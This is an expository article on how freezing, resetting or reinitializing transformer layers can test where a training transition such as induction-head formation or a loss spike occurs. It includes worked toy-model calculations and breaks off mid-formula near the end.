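# Testing where a training transition happens by freezing, resetting or reinitializing transformer layers

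## What freezing, resetting and reinitializing a layer can show

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss falls smoothly for most of a run, but occasionally the loss, the network's behaviour or its internal structure changes abruptly. Such a change is called a transition, and its transition time is the training step at which a stated measure first crosses a stated threshold and stays there.

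To find where in the network a transition happens, researchers can compute statistics for each layer and look for one whose values jump when the transition happens. They can also freeze that layer's weights, reset them to earlier values or reinitialize them at random, and check whether the transition still happens. A complete test would use gradients or curvature to flag a layer, intervene on both that layer and an unflagged one, and compare the results over many random seeds (runs that differ only in their random starting point). No published study seems to have done all of this for a transition in which a model gains a capability. The evidence comes from experiments that do part of it, and interpreting them requires attention to what each intervention removes.

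### A transformer and one of its transitions

An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts off the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its own output. A layer usually contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). If $X$ holds the vectors of all the tokens in a text, one layer computes

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(X')),$$

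where Norm brings the vectors to a standard scale. The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, and it works on each token separately. After the last layer, an output layer converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Information passes between tokens only in the attention block. The block has several heads that work in parallel, each with query, key, value and output weights ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$):

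$$\mathrm{Head}(Z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(ZW_Q)(ZW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) Z\,W_V W_O .$$

Here $Z$ is the normalized input, $d$ is the width of the head, and the mask $M$ hides later tokens from earlier ones. The softmax function turns the scores into an attention pattern, which gives each token positive weights that sum to one over itself and the tokens before it. The query and key weights therefore determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output weights determine what it copies from them. An experimenter can intervene on either pair separately.

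The best-known transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked it through the training of 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. For example, "The Dursleys" recurs in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, and a model predicts the last piece of the name, "leys", much better after induction heads form. Induction heads also make the model worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

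Induction takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer records in each token's residual stream which token came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses its query and key weights to compare the current token with those records, so it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Its value and output weights then raise the probability of that token. Olsson and colleagues explain that a single layer is not enough because, in one layer, an attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, not on what preceded them.

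In the models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this in-context learning as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The gap grew from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there. The training loss also had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

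### How a statistic flags a layer

Write $\theta$ for all the weights, $\theta_\ell$ for those of layer $\ell$, and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The layer gradient norm is the length of the vector of slopes with respect to that layer's weights:

$$g_\ell = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(\theta) \rVert_2 .$$

Under plain gradient descent it is proportional to how far the layer moves in one step. Layer curvature comes from the second derivatives, which form the layer's block of the Hessian matrix, $H_\ell = \partial^2 L/\partial\theta_\ell\,\partial\theta_\ell^\top$. If only this layer's weights move, by a small amount $\delta$, the loss becomes

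$$L(\theta_\ell + \delta) \approx L(\theta_\ell) + \nabla_{\theta_\ell}L^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_\ell\,\delta .$$

The top eigenvalue of $H_\ell$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. A layer or head is flagged when a statistic like these indicates that the transition happens there.

Simply picking the layer with the largest number does not work. Mingze Wang, Lei Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, estimated curvature per weight for each kind of block while they trained GPT-2 and LLaMA language models. Their estimate is

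$$S = \frac{B\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{N},$$

with $B$ the number of examples in the batch, $N$ the number of weights in blocks of that kind, and the gradient computed on labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Embeddings were by far the flattest. Query-key weights came next, then MLPs, then value-output weights, and normalization layers were by far the sharpest. This order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and lasted for the rest of training. A raw ranking would therefore flag a normalization layer in almost any run, with or without a transition. A usable flag has to be a change against the part's own past, or a difference from other parts of the same kind.

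The refined local learning coefficient is a flag of this more careful sort, and it works at the level of single heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, hold all other weights fixed and consider the settings of one head's weights near the current one. Let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of the current loss. The coefficient is

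$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)} .$$

For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss in $k$ dimensions, this value is $k/2$ however steep the bowl is, whereas the trace grows with steepness. Directions in which the loss stays flat lower the value. The researchers estimate it by randomly perturbing the head's weights, with a penalty that keeps them close to where they were, and suitably scaling the average rise in loss.

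Wang and colleagues computed this along a run of about 50,000 steps for every head of a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Heads that ended up with the same function had curves of similar shape. Heads 6 and 7 in the second layer became induction heads. When the loss was measured on computer code, head 7's curve peaked several thousand steps before head 6's. When they ablated each of the two in turn, the remaining improvement in in-context learning coincided with the peak of the other head's curve. This is about the best a flag can do at present, and they still describe the match as a correlation.

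They also caution that the estimator assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and they trust the order of the heads more than the values. When they used the trace of each head's Hessian instead, the results were noisier. Head 7 stood out because its curve peaked late, but the curve of head 6 looked much like those of heads that memorize common phrases, so they could easily have missed head 6 by looking at curvature alone. In three more runs with different seeds, the induction head was head 0 in one, head 6 in another, and heads 1 and 3 in the last. Anyone who wants to intervene on the flagged head therefore has to find it again for each seed.

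Even a clear signal shows only that two changes happened at the same time. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the changes they observed have a common cause. During that period, the model may learn to combine layers through the residual stream, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

There is a further problem, specific to gradients and curvature, which a toy model from Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, brings out. Three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ learn together to reproduce a target:

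$$L = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^{*}_i b^{*}_j c^{*}_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2 .$$

The loss stays on a plateau and then drops abruptly. Its Hessian block for $a$ is $\lVert b\rVert^2\lVert c\rVert^2$ times the identity matrix, so the curvature with respect to $a$ depends only on the sizes of $b$ and $c$. If $a$ were a layer, its curvature would rise sharply as soon as the other two grew, and a researcher could attribute to it a change that took place elsewhere. Direct measures of how close $a$ was to its target were misleading in a similar way. They jumped during ordinary training, but when Singh and colleagues held $b$ and $c$ at their final values from the start, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve while $a$ was trained.

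### What each intervention removes

Freezing holds a layer's weights constant from step $t_0$ to a later step $t_1$ while the rest of the network keeps learning. The layer stops learning, but it keeps what it had learned by $t_0$ and still processes its inputs. Even a layer frozen at its random initial weights passes on a randomly transformed version of its input, which the surrounding layers can often learn to use.

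Resetting replaces a layer's current weights with those from an earlier step of the same run, which removes what the layer has learned since that step. Reinitializing replaces the weights with a fresh random draw, which removes everything the layer has learned and also the random values it started from. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) uses different terms, calling a return to step 0 "re-initialization" and a fresh draw "re-randomization". In the paper's experiments on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits, every layer after the first tolerated a return to its starting weights, but no layer tolerated a fresh draw. Presumably the network had adapted to the original random values, even in layers where learning had added little that mattered.

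Zhang and colleagues tested their networks immediately after the change, without further training. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) also tested without retraining, putting random values into one layer at a time and measuring the angle between the network's output probabilities before and after. This measure detects changes in the network's decisions even when accuracy stays the same. Both designs test what a finished network depends on. Studying a transition requires continuing to train after the reset to see whether the transition happens again, and how soon.

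Clamping fixes activations (the numbers that a layer or head computes from its input) throughout training, and its effect depends on the value chosen. Clamping to zero removes the function of the layer or head. Clamping to a useful value, such as a perfect previous-token attention pattern, provides the function from the first step, so the layer or head no longer needs to learn it.

Installing and freezing trained weights from a run with a different random seed introduces a mismatch unrelated to the function being tested. Singh and colleagues gave new networks the trained first layer of an earlier run and froze it. The second layer learned much faster when the two runs had started from the same seed than when they had started from different ones, even though every one of these first layers had worked in its own network. The mismatch arises because layers pass information through particular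 directions in the residual stream, and those directions differ from seed to seed.

Ablation removes a part's function by setting its output to zero or to an uninformative value. Besides zero, Wang and colleagues used the part's average output over the dataset and its output on other, randomly chosen text. Most ablations take place after training. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from finished small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. This is strong evidence that the finished models use those heads. It doesn't show whether training had to put the function in those heads, since other heads might have taken it over if these had been unavailable from the start.

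### Reading the outcome

The table lists what can happen to the transition when an experimenter freezes a flagged layer and continues training. Its entries also apply to resetting and reinitializing, provided one accounts for what each of these removes.

| Outcome | What it supports | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails: the measure never crosses its threshold | Learning in this layer was necessary, in this network and within this length of run | The freeze left too little capacity for the task, or the run ended before a late transition could arrive |
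| Comes later | Learning in this layer helps to set the transition time | The layer only lost training time, or freezing any layer would slow the run as much |
| Comes earlier | The rest of the network had been waiting for this part, or its movement had been getting in the way | The intervention supplied finished work, or made optimization easier in general |
| Relocates: another layer, head or weight matrix does the work | This place was not required | The other part was already doing some of the work in the untouched run |
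| Unchanged | Learning here during the freeze was not needed | The layer had learned enough before the freeze began, or the measure is too coarse to show a shift |

If the transition does not appear when a layer is frozen at random values, this does not prove that the transition normally happens in that layer. Freezing the layer also reduces the network's effective size, and a smaller network may be unable to do the task regardless of where the transition normally happens. A finite run also cannot show that the transition would never occur, only that it had not occurred by step $N$. This result is more informative if $N$ is many times the usual transition time.

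If freezing a layer delays the transition, the delay should be compared with the length of the freeze. A layer frozen for 5,000 steps before the transition has lost 5,000 steps of learning. If the transition then comes up to 5,000 steps late, lost training time may explain the whole delay. A longer delay needs another explanation, for example that the rest of the network adapted to the frozen layer and later had to undo that adaptation.

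Giving a network part of the solution can make a transition happen earlier. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer in which only one second-layer head was available for induction, and clamped the first layer's computation to a perfect version. The abrupt drop in loss then came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the current token's key with the previous token's, which does what a previous-token head would otherwise do. Two-layer models then went through the transition sooner, and one-layer models went through it for the first time. These results are good evidence that the rest of the network normally has to wait for the supplied part to be learned, but they don't show whether that part could have been learned elsewhere in the network.

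Relocation shows that the transition did not need the flagged head, but that head may well have performed the computation in the untouched run, as the statistic indicated. Singh and colleagues found that any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn their task with the other seven switched off throughout training, only somewhat later. The loss alone would show this delay but not the relocation. Detecting the relocation requires a measurement inside the network, such as scoring every head for induction before and after the intervention.

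### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The claim that a transition "happens in" a layer can mean several things, and an experiment may support only one of them.

A layer is necessary if the transition does not happen without learning in that layer. If the transition fails after the layer is frozen, that is evidence of necessity, subject to the doubts about capacity and run length. An unchanged result is evidence against necessity, but it is less clear when other parts of the network can do the same job. In a fully trained network, Singh and colleagues could ablate any head except the strongest with almost no loss of accuracy, and ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With only the strongest head left on, accuracy was still about 98 percent. Either the strongest head or the seven others together could therefore do nearly the whole job. In such a case the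 set of heads is necessary, and no single freeze will show it.

A layer is sufficient for a transition if learning in that layer alone brings it about. To test this, an experimenter lets the suspected part learn while holding everything else fixed, or clamps the other parts at their finished values. Singh and colleagues used clamping to study the induction circuit, which they split into the first layer's work, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer. With the other two parts supplied, copying was learned along a smooth curve and matching along a nearly smooth one. The abruptness came from parts that had to learn together, each of little use until the others were in place. In such a network, each part can be necessary while none is sufficient for an abrupt change, so a test that singles out one part shows that it contributes to the transition but not that the transition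 happens there.

Specificity is the claim that the flagged layer matters more than other layers, which does not follow from necessity. Induction needs both a previous-token head and an induction head, so blocking all learning in either head's layer could stop the transition. An experimenter who froze only the induction head's layer would see the transition fail and might take the flag as confirmed, although freezing the other layer would have had the same effect. Almost any freeze also impairs learning somewhat, so one would expect a delay after freezing the flagged layer even if the flag were uninformative.

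The remedy is a control freeze: the same intervention, for the same number of steps, on an unflagged part of similar size. If $T_0$ is the transition time of the untouched run, $T_{\text{flag}}$ the time with the flagged layer frozen and $T_{\text{control}}$ the time with the control layer frozen, then the test of necessity looks at $T_{\text{flag}} - T_0$. Specificity depends on

$$(T_{\text{flag}} - T_0) - (T_{\text{control}} - T_0) = T_{\text{flag}} - T_{\text{control}} .$$

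The general effect of freezing a layer cancels out in this difference only if the two layers are alike in the ways that influence that effect. A normalization layer would be a poor control for an MLP, because Mingze Wang and colleagues found that their curvatures are far apart. Another MLP at a similar depth would be better. The comparison also has to hold over many seeds, since one frozen run and one control run may differ no more than two runs without any intervention.

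## A two-parameter model with every outcome worked out

The smallest model with a transition has two weights. It takes in a number, multiplies it by $a$ and then by $b$, and has to learn to return the number unchanged. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-ab)^2 .$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ stand for two layers in series, and any pair with $ab = 1$ solves the task. Both weights start at 0.01. The equations have exact solutions, so we can calculate how each intervention affects the transition, without noise from random seeds or uncertainty about what each layer does.

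### The untouched run

Gradient flow is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. Each weight moves against its own slope:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 one unit of time is 100 steps. Each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight, so both change slowly while they are tiny and speed each other up as they grow. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this the dynamical feedback principle and trace several abrupt changes in neural networks to it.

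Write $u = ab$ for the product. By the product rule, $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(1-u)$. Weights that start equal stay equal, so $a^2+b^2 = 2u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2t}}, \qquad u_0 = 0.0001 .$$

Let the transition time be the moment when $u$ crosses one half. Solving for it gives

$$t_{1/2} = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{u_0}-1\right) \approx \ln\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 4.6 ,$$

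or about 460 steps. The product stays below 0.1 until $t = 3.5$, then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time. A smaller start lengthens only the wait. With both weights at 0.001 the transition comes at 6.9, and the drop in loss is just as steep. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) contains the general form of this result. Training waits near a saddle (a point where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions, here $a=b=0$) for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size. It then moves on in a time that hardly depends on the start.

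In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that a three-layer linear network splits, from suitable starting weights, into many independent copies of this model, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. The formula also approximated their simulations from small random weights, including those of a nonlinear network, though they expect the agreement in the nonlinear case to depend on the task. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), explanations of transformer plateaus by saddles need assumptions such as diagonal attention matrices and starting weights close to zero, so the numbers below don't predict how a transformer will behave. They show which conclusions an intervention can support even when everything about the network is known.

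### What the curvature shows

The second derivatives of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a^2} = b^2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial b^2} = a^2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a\,\partial b} = 2ab-1 .$$

The first two are the layer curvatures of $a$ and $b$. The third is the cross term, which measures how moving one weight changes the slope for the other. The weights are equal throughout the untouched run, so both layer curvatures equal $ab$.

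| Time | $ab$, and the curvature of each layer | Cross term | Gradient of each layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | −1.00 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.005 | −0.99 | 0.073 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | −0.92 | 0.189 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | −0.54 | 0.369 | 0.297 |
| 4.605 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.354 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.38 | 0.259 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

Each layer's curvature rises from 0.0001 to 1, mostly during the transition. A researcher who watches for a jump will flag both layers at the same moment, and only once the loss is already falling. On a logarithmic scale the rise is visible from the start, but it is identical for both layers. The gradients don't distinguish the layers either, since both peak at about $t = 4.3$, shortly before the product reaches one half.

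The Hessian's cross term gives early warning of the transition, but a layer-by-layer calculation leaves it out. On the plateau, the full Hessian has eigenvalues of about +1 and −1. The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which $a$ and $b$ grow together, which leads off the plateau. Each layer looks flat on its own because moving one weight while the other stays at 0.01 barely changes the loss.

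### Freezing one layer

Suppose an experimenter freezes $a$ at 0.01 from the first step. Only $b$ can learn, and the distance left to cover shrinks as

$$1-u(t) = (1-u_0)\,e^{-a^2 t}, \qquad a^2 = 0.0001 .$$

Half-learning now takes $\ln 2/0.0001 \approx 6{,}900$ units of time, about 1,500 times as long as before. The loss declines along one slow exponential, with no plateau or sudden drop. After ten times the usual transition time, $ab$ has reached only 0.005 and the loss is still 0.495. Anyone who stopped there would record that the transition failed, even though the network can still solve the task exactly with $b = 100$ and $b$ is moving toward that value.

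Freezing $b$ instead gives the same number, by symmetry. With $a$ flagged and $b$ as the control, $T_{\text{flag}} - T_{\text{control}}$ is therefore zero. This is correct because the transition is a property of the two parameters together.

Curvature is misleading in the frozen run. The curvature of $b$, the only layer that learns, stays at 0.0001. The curvature of the frozen layer is $b^2$, which reaches 2,500 at half-learning and approaches 10,000 at the end. Choosing the layer with the fastest-growing curvature would therefore select the frozen layer.

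The length of the delay depends partly on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Under Adam, the freeze delays the transition mainly because $b$ has farther to move. It must reach 50 instead of 0.71 for half-learning, so the transition would take roughly 70 times as long as usual instead of 1,500 times.

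The effect of a freeze also depends on what the layer had learned before it began. Freezing $a$ at $t=3$, when it has grown to 0.20, delays half-learning from 4.6 to about 20. Freezing it at $t=4$, when it has reached 0.48, delays half-learning only to 5.9. Freezing the same layer can therefore appear to cause failure, a long delay or hardly any effect, depending on a difference of a few time units in when the freeze starts.

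A temporary freeze is easiest to work out from the sum of the weights, which grows at the rate $(a+b)(1-ab)$. For small starting values this gives

$$t_{1/2} \approx \ln\frac{2}{|a_0+b_0|} .$$

Suppose the experimenter freezes $a$ for the first 4.6 units, the usual transition time, and then releases it. By then $b$ has grown to 0.056 and the sum is 0.066, so half-learning comes 3.4 units after the release, at about 8.0. The transition is therefore 3.4 units late. Lost training time explains all of this delay, which is shorter than the 4.6-unit freeze because $b$ still grew slowly while $a$ was frozen.

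The formula also shows that an unlucky seed can delay the transition by itself. Starting values of 0.012 and −0.011 are about as large as the original ones, but they nearly cancel, which puts the transition at 7.6 with no intervention. If a single frozen run had its transition at 8.0, we couldn't tell whether freezing or an unlucky seed caused the delay.

### Resetting a layer after the transition

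Training ends with $a = b = 1$. The experimenter then resets $a$ to 0.01, leaves $b$ unchanged and continues training. The reset raises the loss to 0.49, almost its starting value, so a test without retraining, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, would class the layer as critical.

With retraining, the recovery is fast. The difference $\delta = a^2-b^2$ stays constant under gradient flow, and the product obeys

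$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2+4u^2}\;(1-u).$$

This is a special case of the equations that Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved for a slightly larger model in *Get rich quick*. In the original run $\delta$ was zero, so the speed started near zero. After the reset $\delta$ is close to −1, so the square root never falls below about 1. The plateau disappears, and the product returns to one half after 0.59 units of time, about an eighth of the original 4.6.

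The recovery is fast because $b$ kept its value of 1, so $a$ now receives a gradient of 0.99 where it once received 0.01. It doesn't show that $a$ was unimportant, since freezing the same layer stopped all visible progress. The reset measures how strongly the rest of the network guides the missing layer back. Resetting both layers brings back the full wait of 4.6. It is therefore useful to pair any layer reset with a second test that resets the flagged layer and its suspected partner together.

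The recovered network also has different weights. Because $\delta$ cannot change, they settle at $a \approx 0.79$ and $b \approx 1.27$, another point on the curve $ab=1$. The network computes the same function as before, but comparing the reset layer's new weights with its old ones would suggest that the layer had learned something else.

Reinitializing $a$ to a small random value has nearly the same effect in this model, even if the new value has the wrong sign, because $b$ soon pulls it across zero. The new value's scale matters more, since it changes $\delta$. Kunin and colleagues found that the balance between layers also affects timing in a transformer. When they shrank the initial token embeddings in a one-layer model learning modular arithmetic, the model reached grokking (abrupt generalization long after memorizing the training data) much sooner. Reinitializing a layer at a different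 scale could therefore change when a transition happens, even if the layer isn't involved in the transition.

### A parallel route

So far the network has had only one way to do the task. Add a second pair of weights beside the first:

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-ab-cd)^2, \qquad a=b=0.01, \quad c=d=0.001 .$$

All four weights grow by the same factor at every moment because both routes are trained on the same remaining error. So $a$ and $b$ stay ten times as large as $c$ and $d$, and $ab$ stays a hundred times as large as $cd$. When learning ends, $ab = 0.990$ and $cd = 0.0099$, so the parallel route contributes about 1 percent of the total.

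Every ordinary check on this network identifies the first route as the one it uses. The curvatures of $a$ and $b$ rise to 0.99, while those of $c$ and $d$ stay below 0.01. Ablating the first route after training raises the loss back to 0.49, while ablating the parallel route raises it by only 0.00005. The flag and the ablation are both correct about this network.

If the experimenter freezes the first route from the start, the parallel route corrects the whole error by itself and goes through the transition at time $\ln(1/0.001) \approx 6.9$. This is relocation with a delay of 2.3. Freezing only $a$ has the same outcome, because $b$ has barely moved by then. As a control, freezing $c$ and $d$ leaves the transition time at 4.6. The first route therefore passes the specificity test, because the transition times under the flagged and control freezes differ by 2.3, but it fails the necessity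 test, because the transition happens without it.

The outcome depends heavily on whether such a spare route exists. Freezing $a$ multiplied the transition time by 1,500 when there was only one route, but by 1.5 when there was a second route that had seemed to contribute almost nothing. Even if the spare route started at 0.0001, the transition would happen at time 9.2, because the delay grows only logarithmically with how far behind the route starts.

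*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes learning in networks with many pathways as a race in which the fastest pathway dominates the solution. In those networks, pathways shared by several tasks are faster, whereas in the two-parameter model the dominant pathway starts ahead. In both cases the other pathway stops growing because the dominant one has eliminated the error that drove its growth, and it can resume growing if the dominant one is removed. Trained transformers show the same pattern when only one of their induction heads is allowed to learn.

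### Three factors

An induction circuit has more than two parts that need each other, which is why Singh and colleagues built their toy model from three vectors. Replacing each vector with a single number gives $L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. If all three start at 0.01 and remain equal to a common value $x$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2(1-x^3).$$

The speed now contains the square of a small number, so the wait grows with $1/x_0$ instead of $\log(1/x_0)$. Half-learning comes at about 99 units of time, compared with 4.6 for two factors. The product takes 98 units to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9. The transition therefore looks far more abrupt, although the climb takes about as long as before.

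With three factors, curvature gives even less warning, and even the full Hessian barely indicates which direction leads off the plateau. Each factor's own curvature starts at 0.00000001, and the cross terms, which were close to −1 with two factors, are about −0.01. Singh and colleagues prove that every entry of the Hessian is zero at the saddle itself, so they had to compare the loss along particular directions to show that the point is a saddle.

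With three factors, freezing one at 0.01 delays half-learning sevenfold, to about 690. This is much milder than the 1,500-fold delay in the two-factor model, and the loss still plateaus and then drops faster, because the two unfrozen factors can make each other grow. How much a freeze slows learning is therefore a poor measure of how important the frozen part is, since all the factors are equally necessary in both models.

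Clamping works in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues held $c$ at its final value from the first step, and the transition came sooner but was still abrupt. In the single-number version, clamping $c$ turns the problem back into the two-factor model and cuts the time from 99 to 4.6. Clamping both $b$ and $c$ leaves the smooth exponential already described, in which $a$ follows $da/dt = 1-a$ and reaches one half after 0.68.

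*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a sharp transition in the loss does not imply an abrupt change in any component, so finding one in a coarse measure does not help identify the components responsible. This needs qualifying for the three-factor model, because all three factors rise sharply together during the untouched run.

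## Freezing the layers where an instability starts

Gradient flow takes vanishingly small steps, so the loss of the two-parameter model could only fall. Real training takes steps of finite length, and a step that is too long for the curvature lands on the far side of a valley, higher up than where it started. When several steps do this in a row, the loss spikes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with the same two weights. Along the valley $ab=1$, the curvature from side to side is $a^2+b^2$, and training with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable when

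$$\eta\,(a^2+b^2) > 2 .$$

In the paper's example, with $\eta = 0.95$, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then settle at a flatter point of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, below the limit of 2.11.

The limit applies to both layers together, which makes it harder to trace a spike to one of them. With $a = 1.4$ and $b = 0.714$ at the same learning rate, each step multiplies a small error $1-ab$ by about $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights that are free to move. If this factor is below −1, the error flips sign and grows at every step.

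| Weights free to move | Learning rate | Curvature | Error multiplied by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.95 | 2.47 | −1.35 | spike |
| $a$ only ($b$ frozen) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.52 | stable |
| $b$ only ($a$ frozen) | 0.95 | 1.96 | −0.86 | stable |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.80 | 2.47 | −0.98 | stable |

The gradient of $b$ is twice as large as that of $a$, and its curvature is nearly four times as large, so a researcher would flag $b$. Freezing either layer prevents the spike, as does slightly lowering the learning rate with both layers free, so preventing the spike by freezing $b$ does not confirm that the instability starts there.

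Researchers have frozen layers to stop sudden losses of accuracy in real transformers, and two of these studies come fairly close to the complete test. Accuracy usually recovers after a drop, so the drop has no transition time in the strict sense of a threshold crossed permanently. The relevant outcomes are whether drops occur and when the first one happens.

### Freezing the patch projection

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Its first layer, the patch projection, multiplies the patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce the vector that starts the residual stream. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained vision transformers without labels, using a method called MoCo v3. The method trains the network to produce similar vectors for two random crops of the same image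 and dissimilar vectors for different images.

To track accuracy during training, Chen and his coauthors classified images every few tens of iterations by their nearest neighbours among these vectors. Other researchers often did this only once per pass through the data, which can hide sudden changes. With 1,000 or 2,000 images per batch, accuracy rose fairly smoothly. With 4,000 it dipped abruptly several times and recovered, and with 6,000 the dips were large. Chen and his coauthors suspect that training partly restarts from a worse position at each dip.

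The damage was easy to miss. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's output vectors. Its accuracy was 72.6% for batches of 2,000, 72.2% for 4,000 and 69.7% for 6,000. None of these runs diverged, and each result looked reasonable by itself. Repeating a run often changed the result by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the spread between repeated runs did not reveal the problem either.

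The gradients gave a sign of where the instability starts. Chen and his coauthors plotted the size of each layer's gradient relative to that layer's usual values and found that a gradient spike accompanied each dip. The spike appeared first in the patch projection and reached the last layers later, after a couple of iterations according to their text and after tens according to the plot's caption. Each training step computes gradients for all layers, so a delay of several steps is a real difference in timing.

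Plotting relative values avoided the usual problem with raw rankings, which is that a layer whose gradient is always large ranks high even when training is stable. Kumar, Dehghani and Houlsby (2023) found in *Dual PatchNorm* that the patch projection's gradient is disproportionately large throughout the ordinary training of a vision transformer. A relative spike is still ambiguous because, as in the two-parameter model, a layer's gradient also depends on the weights of other layers, so a change higher up could show first in the patch projection.

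Chen and his coauthors then froze the patch projection at its random starting values for the whole run. A random projection should preserve the information in a patch, because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 numbers and the projection also outputs 768. Training became smoother and the final accuracy rose. In MoCo v3 the gain grew with the learning rate, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 1.7 points, and accuracy reached 73.4% at the highest rate. This suggests that the gain came from stability, since higher learning rates had produced more dips.

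The freeze also helped in three other self-supervised methods. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points in SimCLR and 1.3 points in BYOL. In SwAV, where an unstable run diverges instead of dipping, the freeze allowed a somewhat higher learning rate without divergence, and the best accuracy rose from 65.8% to 66.4%.

Other interventions on the same layer were less successful. Batch normalization and weight normalization, which rescale the layer's outputs or its weights, did not reduce the instability. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a chosen limit, helped only when the limit was very low, and a limit of zero amounts to freezing the layer. So controlling the layer's scale was not enough, and its updates had to be kept small.

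Chen and his coauthors write that the patch projection, the network's first layer, "is unlikely the essential reason" for the instability, and that the issue concerns all layers. With the patch projection frozen, the network could still become unstable if the learning rate was too high. They chose to freeze this layer partly for convenience, because it is the only layer of the network's main body that is not a transformer block. In a postscript they add that another researcher had seen the same behaviour in a convolutional network trained with labels, so neither the transformer nor the self-supervised task seems essential to it.

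The main thing missing from this experiment is a control that freezes a different layer. A fair control is hard to find because an attention block frozen at random values would lose much of its usefulness, while the patch projection loses almost none.

### Removing the spikes while the layer keeps learning

De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, returned to the problem with a harder training task. Besides matching two large crops of an image, their network had to predict the vector of the full view from a small crop or from a view with a region masked out. They found that freezing the patch projection lowered accuracy, but they don't say by how much or whether the frozen network still had spikes. The result therefore mainly shows that freezing can lower accuracy when the task changes.

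They then let the layer learn and changed the optimizer. Lowering AdamW's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.98 and clipping gradients at 0.5 removed the loss spikes and raised the final accuracy. They made the two changes together, so their comparison does not show how much each contributed.

This seems to undermine the case against the patch projection, since the event disappears without a freeze. Whether it really does depends on how $\beta_2$ works. AdamW divides each weight's step by the square root of $u_t$, a running average of the squared gradient $g_t^2$:

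$$u_t = \beta_2\,u_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

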